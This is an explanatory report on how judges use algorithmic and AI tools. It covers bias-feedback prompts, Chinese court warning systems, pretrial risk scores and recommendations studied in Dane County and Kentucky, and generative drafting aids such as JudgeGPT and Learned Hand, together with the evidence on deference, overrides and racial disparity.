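She acknowledges that a tool that points out gaps could lead the judge beyond the evidence and arguments in the case, so she suggests limiting it to sources such as the parties' submissions. That limit would suit the checkpoints on framing and assumptions, but not the body-of-work checkpoint, which has to use other cases. Another risk is that the software would hold a record of the judge's private deliberations. She would protect this record like notes and draft opinions and bar its use for analytics or for profiling judges. She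 notes that France has banned such profiling even when it is based on public rulings.

Seeing a bias may not correct it. Dominguez Braswell warns that a badly designed checkpoint could entrench a judge's first instinct or give the judge a false sense of having dealt with the problem. A judge who has recorded a view may feel a need to defend it. In an easy case, the judge's final view should match the first one anyway, so a prompt that appeared every time would soon become routine. Dominguez Braswell says developers should validate the design and not presume that it works.

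She thinks the prompts should also take only seconds and arrive at natural pauses, but she expects software companies to resist them because they add friction. For now she approximates the checkpoints by giving existing AI tools standing instructions and her own prompts, an approach she says works inconsistently. Her article is a design proposal and reports no results.

### When superiors see the warning

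Chinese courts already use level 2 flags, but court leaders can see them. The Diplomat (2019) described local efforts to build an "abnormal judgment warning" for rulings that differ significantly from those in similar cases. The Supreme People's Court's *Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) encourage courts to develop such warnings. The document lists the warnings under judicial management, along with the prevention of corruption, and covers tools that help judges with their cases in a separate article.

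Formally, the warnings are advisory. The same document allows AI results only as a reference and gives every user the right to stop using the tools. In March 2026, China's top judge, Zhang Jun, repeated that AI must stay "assistive" and that only judges can bear judicial responsibility (Caixin Global, 2026).

*Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity* (Luo, 2026) uses fieldwork and documents to describe how the warnings work. An alert appears when a draft judgment diverges from earlier rulings or administrative guidelines, and some platforms propose a correction. The judge must justify the departure to the court's leadership before she can proceed. A provincial high court described the change as a move "from person-watching-person to algorithm-watching-person". Internal court authorities often define which cases count as similar, so they also influence what counts as a deviation.

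A judge using this system can still depart from the usual outcome, but conforming is easier. If she changes a sentence only to clear the alert, the software has determined the outcome without recommending one. Her personal responsibility adds to the pressure to conform, because a record that she ignored a warning makes her position worse if a higher court later reverses her.

*Automating Intervention in Chinese Justice* (Papagianneas, 2023) examines supervision platforms in Jiangxi province and the city of Yibin. The platforms mainly identify sensitive cases, such as group disputes that might cause unrest, but they also identify cases that may conflict with an earlier decision of the same court or a higher one. In Yibin, the platform sends flagged cases to a court leader and records any failure to respond. The leader is not allowed to rewrite the ruling, but can demand a report, refer the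 case to a committee or, when necessary, replace the judge. In Jiangxi, higher courts can use data from the platform to evaluate judges' performance.

Papagianneas relied mostly on the courts' own reports, and says they cannot show how judges reacted. According to the Jiangxi report itself, some local courts made little use of the platform. The evidence is therefore stronger on how the systems create pressure than on how much judges give in to it. Fan (樊) (2025), in *被敞视的法官* ("Judges under Panoptic View"), argues that constant visibility tends to make rulings uniform only in form.

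These warnings also detect unusual sentences, not the kind of bias that concerns most Western critics. According to *Same Words, Different Worlds* (Lim and Akdemir, 2026), common law courts treat bias as a threat to individual rights, while Chinese courts treat it as a technical flaw and a threat to social harmony. Transparency lets the parties challenge a decision in common law courts, while in China it makes judges' work visible to their supervisors. A warning about unusual sentences fits the Chinese aims well, but it would not help a group that every judge in the court punished too harshly, because those sentences would not be unusual there.

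Judges in other countries could face similar pressure. Stern, Liebman and colleagues warn in *Automating Fairness?* that enthusiasm for governing by algorithm could become intertwined with attacks on judges' authority elsewhere. Function creep alone could create this pressure if a court first showed flags only to judges and later let managers see them for a reasonable purpose such as training.

The Judicial Commission of New South Wales, in Australia, runs the Judicial Information Research System, a database in which judges can look up the spread of past sentences for an offence. They can narrow the results by features such as a guilty plea or a prior record. Judges choose whether to consult the database, and the system does not alert them if a sentence falls outside the usual range. Lawyers can use the statistics too, so both sides can argue about whether the past cases are comparable.

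Australia's High Court limited the weight of such figures in *Hili v The Queen* (2010). It held that consistency means applying the same legal principles, not reaching numerically equal sentences, and that the range of past sentences is not necessarily the correct range. This protects a judge who has good reasons for an unusual sentence. The system is less useful against personal bias, because a judge cannot see her own habits in statistics for the courts as a whole.

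Publishing flags about named judges would create pressure from outside the court. In many US states judges face elections, and an opponent could use a flag for lenient sentencing in a campaign. Judges whom the test flagged by mistake would find it hard to clear their names, because the explanation would depend on statistics or on details of hundreds of cases. But publicity may also be what makes feedback effective, as a study of basketball referees suggests.

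### Does feedback change behaviour?

Chen ended his 2018 article on human rights abuses by asking whether judges would become less prone to biases if researchers showed them the findings. Still, no published field experiment appears to exist in which courts gave some judges private reports or flags about their own bias and compared their later rulings with those of other judges. Dominguez Braswell cites some evidence that judges can compensate for bias when they know about it and want to correct it, but adds that knowing about bias in the abstract is not enough.

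The effect of flags on legal work in general is a little clearer. *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments*, by Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, presents a tool they built for debt cases in which the defendant never responds. It flags missing legal requirements, such as proof that the debt is recent enough, and quotes the relevant documents so the user can check. In a controlled study of 66 law students, those with the tool were 5.6% more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9% faster. Some of the accuracy gain may have come from speed, because the software marked any requirement left unfinished after ten minutes as satisfied.

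The study supports flags that come with evidence, like Dominguez Braswell's assumptions checkpoint. It is less informative about bias, because a debt file either contains the required document or does not, while a judge can always find some difference between two defendants. The tool also recommended an answer for each requirement, so the study did not test flags alone.

Teaching can change judges' decisions, but not necessarily for the better. By 1990, 40% of US federal judges had attended an economics training programme, which began as a two-week course. Justice Ginsburg was among those who praised it. Chen reports that when trial judges gained more discretion over sentencing, those with the training gave sentences 20% longer than other judges and increased racial and gender disparities. The programme was not about bias, but these results are a reason to measure what judges do after training,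 not just whether they found it useful.

The most encouraging evidence comes from outside the courts, in research on National Basketball Association (NBA) referees that Chen cites, according to UNC Law. An earlier study had found that referees called relatively more fouls on players of a different race from their own, and newspapers covered it widely in May 2007. *Awareness Reduces Racial Bias* (2013), by Pope, Price and Wolfers, compared games before and after the coverage. It found that the bias continued in the seasons between the original data and the publicity, then disappeared. League officials told the researchers that they had not changed referees' training or incentives in response, which makes awareness a plausible explanation.

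Referees are a favourable case for this kind of tool because they make many quick decisions of the same kind, and video lets others review each one. Judges decide more slowly, about cases that differ more, and can give reasons that make a biased ruling look sound. But deciding slowly also gives judges more time to correct themselves, which could help such a tool work in court.

The publicity is a bigger problem for the analogy. Referees read, along with everybody else, that their profession was biased, rather than receiving private reports on their own calls. They may have changed because they expected people to watch them. There was also no comparison group of NBA referees who missed the news. The study is good evidence that a biased pattern can disappear after it is publicized, but it cannot show that a flag visible only to the judge would have the same effect.

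A court system could test this with a randomised trial. The UK judge who said that such a trial would take 500 years was thinking of appeals, and detention decisions accumulate much faster. Suppose that 100 of 200 judges received private reports, and that each judge made 100 detention decisions a year, split evenly between two groups of people. After a year, the court would have a good chance of detecting a change of about four percentage points in the average gap between the groups' detention rates. The change might have to be somewhat larger, because decisions by the same judge tend to resemble each other. The trial would work best for a bias that most judges share. If only 20 of the 200 judges had a ten-point gap and the rest had none, the average gap would be one point, and the trial would probably not detect the change even if the reports eliminated it.

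## Do judges follow risk scores and recommendations?

Judges follow risk scores (level 3) and recommendations (level 4) some of the time, but usually not enough to change much. American courts have used both long enough for researchers to compare decisions with and without them, which nobody has yet done for private reports on a judge's own bias. A 2026 review by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. The review distinguishes whether a tool predicts well, whether it predicts better than judges do, and whether judges decide better when they have it, since even an accurate score achieves little if judges disregard it.

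Much of the evidence on whether these tools affect incarceration compares courts before and after they adopted one. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review cites a 2019 meta-analysis by Viljoen and colleagues, which pooled 22 observational studies and found lower incarceration where courts used the tools, with an odds ratio of 0.63. The review calls this a small reduction, although it would bring a 40% incarceration rate down to about 30%. The quality of the studies is a bigger problem, since more than half had a serious risk of bias and Viljoen and colleagues rated the overall evidence as weak.

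Courts also tend to adopt risk scores alongside other changes. Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, began using the Public Safety Assessment in 2014. According to MDRC's *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment*, the county released more defendants without an increase in missed court dates or new charges. But the tool replaced an earlier risk assessment, and the county changed other policies too, so the result cannot be attributed to the new scores alone.

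### The Dane County trial

A randomised trial avoids this problem. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the first such trial of how a modern risk score affects judges' decisions in a working criminal court. It ran in Dane County, Wisconsin, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019.

Court staff calculated the Public Safety Assessment for all eligible cases, but gave the result to the judge at the defendant's first hearing only if the case number was even. A clerk assigned the numbers in sequence and nobody else knew which number was next, so prosecutors could not control whether the judge received the result in a given case.

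The judge chose between a signature bond, which releases a defendant who signs a promise to return, and cash bail, which requires a deposit. The tool gave one score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court, another for the risk of a new arrest, and a warning flag for violence. A second formula combined these with local policy to recommend a signature bond or cash bail. The trial therefore tested levels 3 and 4 together. In every case the judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and the lawyers could add facts such as the defendant's job or family ties.

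*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 first arrests from the early part of the trial. The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in 30.1% of cases when staff withheld it and in 24.5% when the judge saw it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the judge followed the recommendations 70% of the time, but the judge agreed with them about that often without seeing them. Showing the recommendation reduced disagreement by 5.6 percentage points (plus or minus about four), or about a fifth.

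The counts in the study also show where the changes happened.

| The tool's recommendation | Judge ordered cash bail without seeing it | Judge ordered cash bail after seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 15% of 599 cases | 11% of 613 cases |
| Cash bail | 43% of 344 cases | 52% of 335 cases |

The judge's decisions moved towards the tool's recommendations in both rows, although the smaller change could be due to chance. The two shifts almost cancelled out, so about a quarter of defendants had to post cash bail in each half of the trial. The tool changed which defendants had to pay, even though the overall rates alone would suggest that the judge ignored it.

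The trial's final results, reported by Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024) in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, follow the same pattern. Among defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new arrest, for example, 45% received a signature bond with the tool, compared with 58% without it. Nearly all of the difference was made up by bail of $500 or less, so the tool made the court only slightly stricter with these defendants.

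### Were the decisions any better?

A judge at a bail hearing can make the mistake of giving a signature bond to someone who then misses court or commits a crime, or of requiring cash bail from someone who would have behaved well without it. Researchers can directly count only the first kind of mistake.

Randomisation gets around this by making the two halves of the trial alike. Suppose each half has 1,000 defendants, 750 of whom would return to court if released on a signature bond. Nobody can observe that number, but it should be about the same in both halves. Without the tool, the judge gives 700 signature bonds, and 180 of those defendants miss court while 520 return. With the tool, the judge again gives 700, and 170 miss court while 530 return. Wrongful leniency has fallen by 10 cases. Needless cash bail must also have fallen by 10, because 10 more reliable defendants received signature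 bonds. The tool has therefore prevented 20 mistakes, even though the total number of mistakes is unknown.

Ben-Michael and colleagues used this reasoning to compare the judge's real decisions. They found no significant difference in either kind of mistake for missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes. The result was the same for white and non-white defendants and for men and women.

The researchers also estimated the results if the recommendations had decided every case. The recommendations were harsher than the judge's decisions, and following them would have led to more needless cash bail, especially for non-white defendants. The judge therefore had good reason to override the tool often. Whether the judge did better overall depends partly on how bad each type of mistake is. For missed court dates, the data favour the judge if needless cash bail is at least 1.63 times as bad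 as a mistaken signature bond. For violent crime, the threshold is only about a third as bad. Below these thresholds, the comparison is inconclusive.

Seeing the recommendations did not make the judge better at choosing which ones to reject. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated that the court would do best to show them only for defendants with several high scores, but that this would prevent only about one mistake in 100 cases.

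Danser and colleagues tentatively suggest that outcomes did not improve because the tool did not separate risky defendants from safe ones very well in Dane County, where people with quite different scores missed court at similar rates, and because the choice of bail hardly affected behaviour. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave on a signature bond but not under a stricter bail decision. If that is right, even a judge who always followed the tool's recommendations could not have reduced crime or missed court dates much. The number of days defendants spent in jail before their cases ended did not change either.

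In December 2019, four years before the final report on these results, the county announced that staff would print the assessment for every eligible defendant in custody from 3 January 2020. The announcement was made in a memo, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019).

### One judge, every other case

Raji and Liu (2025) point out in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* that the early data come from a single judge. Almost 1,900 cases are enough to measure that judge's habits fairly well, but they provide very little evidence of how much judges differ. Another judge might have ignored every recommendation or followed all of them. The final report covers more cases and refers to several court commissioners, the officials who conduct these hearings, but is still limited to one county and one tool.

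Raji and Liu also argue that the way researchers assign cases can change how far a judge relies on the tool. The Dane County judge saw it in only half of the cases. Someone who wants to treat all defendants alike might respond by paying little attention to information that is missing half the time. In the simplest version of their model, the chance that a judge gives way when she disagrees with the tool is:

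J = b + a × s

Here b is her basic willingness to follow the tool, s is the share of her earlier cases in which she saw it, and a is how much that exposure affects her. Suppose b is 0.1, a is 0.2, and she would otherwise disagree with 30 of every 100 recommendations. If she sees the tool in half of her cases, J is 0.2 and she changes 6 of those 30 decisions. If she sees it every time, J is 0.3 and she changes 9. The trial would then underestimate the effect of full adoption by a third.

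Other habits would cause the opposite error. A judge might tire of high-risk warnings as they become more common. She would then respond to each one more strongly during a trial that showed her only half of them than she would afterwards. In a third version of the model, she loses trust as she sees the tool make mistakes, so her reliance would depend on the accuracy of the tool in the trial.

Raji and Liu simulated these habits with the Dane County data. When they changed how often each simulated judge saw the tool, the estimated effect on decisions changed up to tenfold for non-white women and hardly at all for white men. Because the judges were simulated, the results show that the problem could be large but not that it was large in Dane County.

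In the 2025 version of *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues assume that seeing the tool in earlier cases did not affect the judge's later decisions. They used only first arrests to make this more plausible, and they cite supporting evidence from the same trial. Using first arrests prevents one defendant from appearing in both halves of the trial, but the judge can still learn from the tool. After a few months of seeing the scores, a judge may start to weigh criminal history as the tool does, even in cases where the scores aren't shown. Raji and Liu add that the earlier test for such effects shuffled the order of cases. Shuffling leaves a judge's average exposure unchanged, so the test would miss this kind of influence.

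The alternative is to assign judges instead of cases, so that some always see the tool and others never do. This is closer to how a court would use it. But judges differ in severity, so the trial needs many of them to separate the tool's effect from differences between the judges in each group. A trial could also vary the share of cases in which different judges see the tool, which would measure the effect of exposure directly.

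### Kentucky: the same predictions with a new recommendation

The Dane County judge received the scores and the recommendation together, so the trial cannot show which had the effect. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) uses a natural experiment in Kentucky to separate the two.

In Kentucky, a court officer called a judge within 24 hours of a defendant's arrival in jail, described the case and could mention the defendant's risk level. The judge then decided on bail within minutes. The risk tool was a checklist that gave each defendant 0 to 24 points, but judges heard only whether the risk was low (0 to 5 points), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 or more).

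From 8 June 2011, a state law recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants and did not change how officers calculated the points. A judge could override the recommendation by giving a short reason, such as "flight risk".

The recommendation gave judges no information about the defendant beyond the risk level, so it should have had no effect if they cared only about predictions. In Albright's data on about 131,000 cases, the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants given bail without money rose by 15 percentage points, from 31%. High-risk defendants saw no similar rise.

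The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some might previously have skipped. To account for this, Albright compared defendants just above and just below the line between 13 and 14 points, who were almost equally risky but whom the law treated differently. After the law changed, those just below the line were 12.7 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail. Before the change, they had already been 6.5 percentage points more likely to avoid it, partly because judges heard "moderate" instead of "high". The recommendation therefore seems to account for the remaining 6.2 percentage points.

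Some of that effect might still come from judges hearing the risk level for the first time. Albright checked this at the line between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. The gap there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after it, which suggests that judges had already used the risk level in about 80% of cases. Correcting for the other 20% reduces the effect of the recommendation to between 4.6 and 6.2 points. Just above the line where the recommendation changes, 16% of defendants avoided money bail, so this is a relative increase of 30–40%.

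The result can be correctly stated as a 40% increase or as about 5 more defendants in every 100, though the first sounds larger. The second figure is close to the change in agreement in Dane County. The effect was larger among the safest defendants. For those charged with a misdemeanour who had no risk factors, the share given bail without money rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%. This is the clearest evidence that the recommendation itself mattered, because judges can easily see without software that these defendants are low risk.

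The legislature also had to choose which scores would lead to a recommendation of release without money bail. About 90% of defendants were at low or moderate risk, yet judges had been releasing only 32% of all defendants without money bail. Albright calculates that a recommendation matching their existing practice would have covered only scores below 4. The legislature set the limit at 14 because it wanted more people released. A different legislature could have used the same scores to recommend stricter bail.

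Megan Stevenson studied the same law in 2018, but she measured its overall effect. Albright isolates the effect of the recommendation, which matters for deciding where advice ends. A court that wants to inform its judges without steering them has a reason to stop at level 3.

### Does a recommendation protect judges from blame?

Albright explains the effect by the blame judges face for visible mistakes. Everyone can see the error when a judge releases somebody who then commits a crime, but nobody can prove that a harmless person she kept in jail would have behaved, so she has a reason to be too strict. A recommendation to release weakens that reason because she can say that she did what the state advised.

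In Albright's model, a judge requires money bail when:

pₘ × cₘ > p_d × c_d

Here pₘ is the chance of misconduct if the judge does not require money bail, and cₘ is the blame she would face for it. The chance that money bail keeps the defendant in jail is p_d, and c_d is how bad it is for her to jail somebody. If pₘ is 0.2, cₘ is 10, p_d is 0.5 and c_d is 3, the left side is 2 and the right side is 1.5, so she requires money bail. If the recommendation reduces the blame from 10 to 6, the left side falls to 1.2 and she doesn't require it, even though her view of the defendant hasn't changed.

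Conversely, a judge who releases a defendant when the tool recommends cash bail takes a greater personal risk than she would have without the tool. In Dane County, the larger of the two shifts was towards cash bail in cases where the tool recommended it. That fits the theory, but it would also fit if judges simply learned something from the scores.

*The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* (Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, 2024) tested whether the public assigns blame this way. In the first experiment, 2,765 Americans read about a judge who gave probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then killed a pedestrian while driving drunk again. Some read that the judge had decided alone. Others read that an algorithm, a probation officer or both had recommended probation and the judge agreed, or had recommended prison and the judge disagreed. Participants then rated how much the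 judge was to blame.

Following an algorithm's advice did not protect judges from blame in Ozer and colleagues' first experiment. On average, participants blamed a judge who agreed with the algorithm about 9% more than one who decided alone, and a judge who rejected its advice about 6% more. The difference between these two increases was not significant, and neither was the difference between advice from software and advice from people. The researchers also found no effect on whether people would vote for the judge. In a second experiment with 1,423 participants, neither increase in blame was significant. The researchers warn against making much of the small increases.

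Participants disagreed somewhat about how much blame the judge deserved. When the judge rejected the algorithm's advice, those with the most trust in experts blamed the judge about 33% more than those with the least. Some participants also seemed to blame a judge who followed the algorithm for not using his or her own judgment, though Ozer and colleagues consider the evidence for this fragile. Following the tool might therefore protect a judge from some blame in a county where people trust experts, but might not elsewhere.

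These results weaken Albright's account but do not refute it. Ozer and colleagues measured how the public assigns blame, but a judge acts on the blame she expects. She may misjudge the public's reaction, or worry more about a newspaper or an election opponent than about the average voter. Kentucky's recommendation also came from a state law, which gives a judge a better excuse than software does. Albright cites reports that judges in New York routinely said they had released people only because the law forced them to.

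Fear of blame may not fully explain what happened in Kentucky. Some judges may have followed the recommendation because they thought the legislature was entitled to set bail policy, and others because agreeing was easier than giving a reason for refusing. Albright shows that the recommendation changed decisions without adding much information, but one cannot tell from her data what the judges were thinking. Surveying judges about the criticism they expect after each kind of mistake would test the blame explanation more directly.

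### What happened to racial disparity?

Dane County looked for a risk tool partly because it was concerned about racial disparity. Danser and colleagues found no significant change in any of their measures of racial fairness. The tool did not make disparities worse, but it also did not reduce them as the county had hoped.

Imai and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion about race from the early data. They also found what they describe as only suggestive evidence that the tool made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter with men who had high scores, which would widen the gap between the sexes. Only 8% of the early cases involved non-white women, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect on them.

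Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 2024 review by Lawson and colleagues, who found little evidence in 21 articles that the tools affected racial or ethnic groups differently, but said that good studies are scarce.

Albright's main estimates for Kentucky adjust for defendants' race but do not compare the recommendation's effect on Black and white defendants. The recommendation could have widened or narrowed the racial gap. A group with more people at 14 points or above would have received fewer recommendations for release. But if judges had previously been harsher towards that group's low-risk members, a rule that treated all low-risk defendants alike could have helped those members most.

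The clearest racial pattern comes from Virginia, which in 2003 introduced a tool that recommends alternatives to incarceration for low-risk offenders. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that when judges departed from the tool, offenders' age, marital status and employment were associated with more lenient sentences, while Black offenders received longer ones. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think the racial difference may reflect the judges' own bias. New York's bias subcommittee was worried about the same pattern when it proposed reviewing judges who reject lenient advice.

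An even-handed tool can still lead to unequal results if judges override it more often for one group. Suppose it recommends an alternative to prison for 100 white and 100 Black offenders with the same scores. If judges follow the recommendation for 50 of the white offenders and 40 of the Black offenders, the disparity comes entirely from the overrides. A court can learn whether its disparities come from overrides or scores by publishing override rates by race alongside the tool's error rates.

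### Do overrides improve decisions?

An override is useful if the judge has important information that the algorithm lacks. In a study of 62 judges by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (also described by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi), some judges did better than the algorithm's recommendations and others did not. To find out why, the researchers collected facts that the algorithm didn't have, such as homelessness, an out-of-state address, aggravating circumstances and the view of a pretrial officer.

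The better judges were less likely to release people when there were aggravating circumstances or a charge of violence against an adult. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, although this did not predict misconduct very well. Both groups used information that the software did not have, but only the better judges used the right information. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi do not report how the overrides affected racial disparity in this study, and they treat its results as suggestive because it included few judges.

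The Virginia evidence is harder to interpret because whether judges were right to override the recommendations depends on the goal. Stevenson and Doleac estimated that if judges had always followed the recommendations for alternatives to incarceration, sentences would have been shorter and incarceration lower, but reoffending slightly higher. The legislature had introduced the tool mainly to keep low-risk offenders out of prison, so many of the overrides were mistakes by its standards, though a judge who cared more about preventing crime might defend them.

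The estimate also assumes that imprisoned offenders would have reoffended as often as released ones with the same score. If judges imprisoned people because of real dangers that the score missed, the true increase in reoffending would have been larger than estimated.

These studies suggest that courts should not aim for a particular override rate. Pressure to override less would prevent mistakes by the weaker judges in Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's study but worsen the decisions of the better ones. It would be more useful to tell judges which of their reasons for overriding the tool turned out to predict misconduct.

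### Why frequent overrides do not rule out automation bias

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find no evidence that judges rely too much on risk tools. Judges often override the tools, and in Virginia the tool's influence on sentences fell over time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that these findings should reduce fears of automation bias, although they want longer studies.

The evidence rules out blind obedience, but an overall override rate doesn't separate rejections of good advice from rejections of bad advice. A judge who rejects 30 recommendations in 100 may have rejected mostly sound ones. She may also check carefully in serious cases and agree without checking in the rest. The decline in Virginia could mean that judges had learned to spot the tool's errors, or that they had gone back to their old habits.

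Low compliance with a recommendation can hide its strong influence on judges, as it did in Kentucky. Even after the law changed, judges there required money bail for more than half of the defendants whom the law recommended releasing without it, but the recommendation still changed the outcome for many thousands of people.

A proper test has to compare judges' decisions when the advice is wrong with their decisions in similar cases without advice. The Dane County trial comes closest to this. If the judge had accepted harsh recommendations uncritically, needless cash bail should have risen in the cases where staff supplied them, but Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant increase. This is reasonable evidence against strong automation bias in one judge, though the trial could have missed a weaker tendency. Laboratory studies can introduce deliberate errors, which no court would allow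 in a real bail hearing.

PBS Wisconsin described a Dane County bail hearing for a man who had missed a court date and had three pending misdemeanour cases, one of them over an alleged attack on his fiancée. The prosecution wanted $300 cash bail, and the defence asked for a signature bond. The court official called it a close call, agreed to "go along with the Public Safety Assessment" and ordered the signature bond.

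The official listened to both sides before consulting the tool, which is how advisory use should begin, but followed its output once the arguments seemed evenly balanced. An official who did this in every close case would still override the tool whenever the answer seemed obvious. The overall override rate might therefore look reassuring even though the official was deferring to the tool in the cases that most needed human judgment.

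## What changes when the tool drafts the ruling?

A risk score gives the judge one number to weigh against everything else she knows about a case. A draft ruling (level 5) frames the dispute, selects the facts that matter and gives reasons for an outcome. If she has not studied the file first, she may learn about the case from the draft, with no view of her own to compare it with.

Suppose an employee sues over her dismissal, and the employer asks the court to end the case without a trial because nobody disputes the important facts. The tool's draft ruling says that she received three written warnings and never contested them. Both statements are true and linked to the documents, but the draft leaves out an email in which her manager called the warnings a formality. A judge who distrusts a score from an advisory tool can set it aside and still have the rest of the file in front of her. To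 reject this draft, she would have to find the email and then rewrite most of the ruling.

A judge's written reasons are one of the few outward signs of independent reasoning. In *Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court relied partly on the reasons the sentencing judge had given besides the risk score. If software drafts them, well-argued reasons no longer show that the judge thought the case through.

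### The JudgeGPT trial

In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) report the first large field experiment with generative AI in a national court system. They worked with Pakistan's judiciary to build trial judges a chatbot, JudgeGPT, based on OpenAI's GPT-4 models. When a judge types a request, a search engine finds the ten most relevant passages in a collection of about 129,000 rulings and statutes, and the model answers with footnotes to those passages. Judges can use JudgeGPT to draft rulings, but also for research, translation and correcting their own text.

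The researchers randomly assigned 1,559 judges from 118 district courts, about half of the country's trial judges, to three groups. The first group, of 1,197 judges, received JudgeGPT and six lectures on using it, including practice in checking its sources. Another 180 received JudgeGPT with a general course on law and technology, and 182 took the general course without JudgeGPT.

Court statistics cover districts, not individual judges, so Mehmood and colleagues compared districts by the share of their judges who joined the first trained group in March 2024. They estimate that raising this share from zero to 100% would add 9,239 resolved cases a year. The share in the median district was about 20%, which implies 1,848 more cases a year (0.2 × 9,239), or 6.3% of the average district's total. Appeals per 1,000 resolved cases fell by less than 1%.

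The estimate is less reliable than it looks. Pakistan's district courts closed 50% more cases in 2024 than in 2023, so the researchers were trying to detect a modest effect in a very unusual year. They randomised judges, not districts, and a district's share of trained judges also depended on how many of its judges had volunteered. Their summary statistics list a maximum share of 48, although a share cannot exceed 1. This may be a labelling mistake, but if the same figures went into the main calculation, a few districts could account for much of the result. An alternative calculation using the number of trained judges also shows an increase, but with far more uncertainty.

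In the group without JudgeGPT, 55% of judges said they used generative AI in their work at least once or twice a week, so the trial did not compare AI with no AI. The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs* concludes that most of the gains disappear without targeted training. Untrained judges did use JudgeGPT much less, but Mehmood and colleagues could not separately estimate how many cases those judges resolved. The number of active users also fell from 692 in March 2025 to 234 in May 2026, so any gain in 2024 may not have lasted.

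### Quality and bias in the written rulings

Another OpenAI model, GPT-5-mini, compared the quality of each judge's rulings from before and after the course. It rated the later ruling better in about 59% of comparisons for judges with JudgeGPT and targeted training, and in 42% for judges without JudgeGPT. Two Pakistani lawyers who reviewed a sample agreed with the model's ratings 71% of the time, about as often as they agreed with each other. The improvement could be due to chance. Judges submitted these rulings through the course, so they may have chosen their better work.

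GPT-5-mini scored the rulings from 0 to 3 for bias against women and for appeals to Islamic authority beyond what the case required. JudgeGPT with targeted training raised the gender score by 0.009 points and lowered the religion score by 0.03, but neither change was statistically significant. The uncertainty is large, though. The gender result is compatible with a rise or fall of about 0.15 points, more than half the average score of 0.26 among judges without JudgeGPT.

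These scores measure language, and a judge can write politely about women while ruling against them more often. The trial is therefore evidence that JudgeGPT did not make rulings sound much more prejudiced, but it does not show whether the decisions became more or less fair.

### How much judges handed over

JudgeGPT ran on the researchers' own platform, so they could study what judges typed. They used a language model to classify each conversation by what the judge seemed to want. On average, a judge wanted general information, such as the time limit for an application, in 55% of conversations. In another 17%, the judge had apparently made all the choices and wanted a text written or corrected.

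Judges had about 135,000 conversations with JudgeGPT between March 2024 and May 2026. In 18% of conversations, which would be about 24,000, the judge asked for an outcome, the reasoning or a whole ruling while supplying little beyond the facts. Mehmood and colleagues call this "substantive AI delegation". One judge described two brothers' dispute over their late father's business and asked, "what should be the fate of case?" Judges varied in how often they delegated, and half did so in no more than one conversation in eight.

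The 18% may overstate how often judges gave up the decision, since only about 8% of conversations asked what to decide in a particular case, and some of those judges may have wanted to test a view they already held. It may also understate how often they gave up the reasoning. The coding instructions use "The defendant is acquitted. Draft the order" as an example of a task fully specified by the judge, but a judge who typed that would have supplied only the outcome and left the software to find the reasons.

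Targeted training moved judges towards editing and summarising and away from open-ended legal questions, which are more likely to produce invented answers. The course presented summarising as low-risk, although a judge can easily miss what a summary leaves out. Training also seems to have encouraged judges to decide before asking the tool for a text. Mehmood and colleagues don't state how much the share of delegated work changed. Even if the share fell, the amount of delegated work may have risen, because after 40 weeks the judges with targeted training had sent over 200 prompts each, compared with fewer than 50 for those with the general course. The share would have had to fall by about three-quarters just to keep the number of requests delegating work level.

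### What happened when a draft was wrong?

The trial cannot show what changes when the tool drafts the ruling, because the coding covered the judges' prompts but not JudgeGPT's answers, and nobody compared its drafts with the final rulings to see which mistakes remained.

Appeal rates are a poor measure of whether rulings are correct. Many litigants cannot afford to appeal, and others will not realise that the ruling overlooked something. A wrong but persuasive ruling might even attract fewer appeals than a correct but clumsy one. Mehmood and colleagues counted appeals to other judges in the district courts, and it may be years before they can study reversals by higher courts.

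The judges also had little time for checking. They reported deciding about 120 cases a month and spending 16 hours a week on research and writing, or just over half an hour per case. The Decoder predicts larger gains from newer models, which reason at length before answering and invent less than GPT-4 did. These models should produce fewer wrong drafts, but the trial does not show whether judges would catch the rest.

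### California's Learned Hand pilots

Two California courts are testing software designed specifically to prepare rulings. Shlomo Klapper, a former law clerk, founded its maker, Learned Hand, in 2024. The software combines language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to CalMatters' *California judges are testing a new AI clerk*. A judge uploads the case file and receives summaries, research, analysis and drafts, which Learned Hand says link automatically to the source documents. KFI AM 640's *L.A. County Courts Test AI Tool to Help Judges Write Rulings* (2026) adds that the software can use samples of a judge's writing to match her style, and that it checks every sentence of a generated order against its cited sources.

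This checking should catch invented cases, but not an omission like the missing email in the dismissal case.

| | Los Angeles County | Riverside County |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | About $314,000, into early 2027 | $10,000 |
| Users | Six civil judges and their research attorneys | Seven civil and probate attorneys |
| Reported use | Research, summaries and help with tentative rulings | Research memos, but no tentative rulings |
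| Possible criminal work | Motions to exclude evidence, and challenges to convictions | The court suggested death penalty petitions and parole revocation |

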